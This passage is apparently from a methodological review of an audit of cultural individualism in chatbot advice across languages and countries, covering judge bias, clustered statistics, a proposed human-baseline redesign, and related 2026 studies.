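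The duplicate messages do help check whether the user's country influenced the judges, who knew the country but did not see the dilemma. Answers to the same English messages averaged 4.23 when the judges thought the user was American and 4.17 when they thought the user was Nigerian, so the country seems to have made little difference, at least for this pair.

The language of the answer may matter more. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same content in different languages, especially languages with little training text. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared four judges in 27 languages. Writing the judge's instructions in the language of the content raised some judges' scores and lowered others', and averaging the scores across judges hid this. The 0.14-point shifts for Claude and Gemini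 are small enough that such effects could explain them.

The contrast between Claude and Gemini is more convincing than either shift alone. The same judges scored both models, so a judge that gave high scores to anything in Hindi would have moved both in the same direction. The results give little reason to say that Gemini responds to language and GPT-5.4 does not. Gemini's shift was +0.139 (p = .034) and GPT-5.4's was +0.094 (p = .097), so the two may not differ.

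### Ten dilemmas and 840 answers

The simple test of the average gap (t = 15.65) treats the 840 answers as independent. They come from only ten dilemmas and ten countries, so Jeripity Venkata also fitted multilevel models. For Claude, these gave z values from 3.86 to 6.81, compared with t = 10.80 from the simple test. Ignoring the clustering makes a result look more certain than it is, yet the paper calls the simple test conservative for ignoring it.

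Each multilevel model allowed for dilemmas, for countries or for combinations of the two, but none included separate terms for dilemmas and countries together. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if one did. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.40, with 27% of the variance between dilemmas and 19% between countries. The standard error of the average gap is then roughly:

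√(0.27 × 1.40²/10 + 0.19 × 1.40²/10) = 0.30

The average gap of 0.76 is about 2.5 times this standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4. The gap is still probably above zero, but the evidence is far weaker than t = 15.65 suggests.

### Results that don't depend on the anchors

Some findings are still valid because the anchors cancel out. All three models answered the same dilemmas for the same countries, so the difference between any two models' gaps equals the difference between their advice scores. Gemini's advice was 0.43 points less individualist than Claude's and 0.46 points less individualist than GPT-5.4's.

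The models also responded to the stated country. In English, "I am from India" lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.05, while "I am from Germany" raised it slightly, to 4.40. The effect was usually similar in the local language, where the sentence lowered the score in seven of the nine countries, though the drop in Russia was tiny.

Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives the average advice score for each dilemma. It was about 4.3 for keeping a job after marriage and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models' advice was therefore much more cautious about defying a boss than about defying a family.

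It is less certain that scores above 3 show an individualist bias, because most of the dilemmas favor the individualist choice. The user hates the degree, wants to keep the job, or feels a need for therapy, so a model that simply takes the user's side will score high. Testers could check this with mirrored dilemmas, such as one in which the user wants to accept the family's match and friends insist that the user wait for love. A model with individualist values might still tell this user to wait, but one that sides with users would support the marriage.

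The result also depends on which human responses the models are compared with. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with replies on Reddit's relationship advice forum. Where commenters recommended leaving a partner, the models suggested communication and working through problems. The same model could therefore seem too individualist when compared with a survey and too reluctant to recommend leaving when compared with Reddit. The finding also complicates Jeripity Venkata's suggestion that models learned their individualism from relationship forums.

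### Repairing the design

The audit needs human answers to the dilemmas themselves. In the repaired version proposed here, people in each country would advise the same users, and the same judges would score the people and the models:

1. Write 40 dilemmas, half of them mirrored versions of the other half.
2. In each country, ask 200 adults to advise on four dilemmas each, in their own words and before they see any AI advice. This gives 20 human answers per dilemma.
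3. Have the models answer the same dilemmas in the same language, with the country stated.
4. Shorten every answer to its recommendation and main reason, and translate them all into one language.
5. Show the judges the dilemma and the answer, but not the country or the source.
6. Subtract the average human score from the model's score for each dilemma and country.

Both scores are now on the same scale. If the judges add b points to everything from one country, the error cancels when you subtract: (model + b) - (people + b) = model - people. This works only if the judges treat human and machine writing alike, so people from each country should score a sample too. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports a check of this kind on two model judges that rated whether advice matched a local norm. Three people labeled 35 answers each and agreed with the judges about 86% of the time.

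In the arranged marriage case, the models' advice to Nigerian users might average 3.8. If adults in Lagos averaged 3.7, the audit's largest gap would almost disappear. If they averaged 2.5, the gap would be real, and its size, 1.3 points, would be meaningful. The spread of the human answers would also show whether the models' advice was unusual or one of several common opinions.

Recruiting enough people is feasible. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbots, recruited 1,100 participants in ten countries, including Nigeria, India and Japan. The researchers excluded another 342 people who failed an attention check, and dropped China because the model was not accessible there. Access would not matter in the design described here, because participants never use the model.

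Some people will now ask a chatbot to write their answer. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) replaced about 12% of their human responses because they were too similar to AI output. Chatbots can also affect the answers people write themselves. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot reused its words in their own advice. Testers who record chatbot use can compare the answers of frequent users with everyone else's.

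### What newer studies found

Several studies from 2026 carry out parts of this design. Wu and Piper asked both people and models to state the morals of 14 novels from 14 countries, based on summaries that were each translated into 14 languages. They collected 588 morals from people. Morals from the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, varied less between languages than those from people. Yet human raters preferred the leading models' morals, so people don't necessarily dislike uniform judgments.

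The differences between people writing in different languages were also small. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages, and only 0.011 higher if they wrote in the same one (p = .054). A repaired audit might therefore show far more disagreement within countries than between them.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked several models and people in five countries to choose between following a local custom and a personal preference. The models favored the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and the custom more often in South and East Asian ones. This fits the audit's results for India, China and Germany, but not for Mexico, where stating the country made the advice much less individualist. The models could often match the majority's choice, but their correlation with the distribution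 of human answers never exceeded 0.24. People agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own country, which is another reason not to use one anchor per country.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 600 real questions from an advice forum in 13 languages. They translated all the answers into English before scoring them, so the judge compared answers in one language. The models gave different advice when answering in Korean, for example, than when answering in English "as a native Korean speaker." In a separate task with three possible actions, the models chose confrontation more often when using the persona in English than when answering in the native language, and chose less direct approaches, such as compromise, less often. These results support the audit's decision to separate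 language from stated identity, although here the model took on the identity instead of the user stating it. Won and Hu had no answers from native speakers, so they can't say which version is closer to what people in Korea would advise.

In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three local annotators rate whether each of the model's responses is acceptable and respectful in their own culture, separately from whether it is safe. These ratings come closer to testing acceptance than the repaired audit would.

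The study most relevant to Japan is *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* by Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026). More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires about their values and then ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language model that sorted people's answers into categories may have caused some of the poor prediction, but the result suggests that even a well-chosen survey question would be a poor basis for advice.

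Yao and colleagues also asked people for their own views and, separately, for what their community expected. When models simulated members of these cultures, the models' answers were nearly always closer to the community's expectations than to people's own values. This gives some support to Jeripity Venkata's explanation for Japan, because a model could be giving Japanese users the advice those users think their society expects. Researchers could test this in a repaired audit by asking Japanese participants both what they would tell the user and what they think most people in Japan would say.
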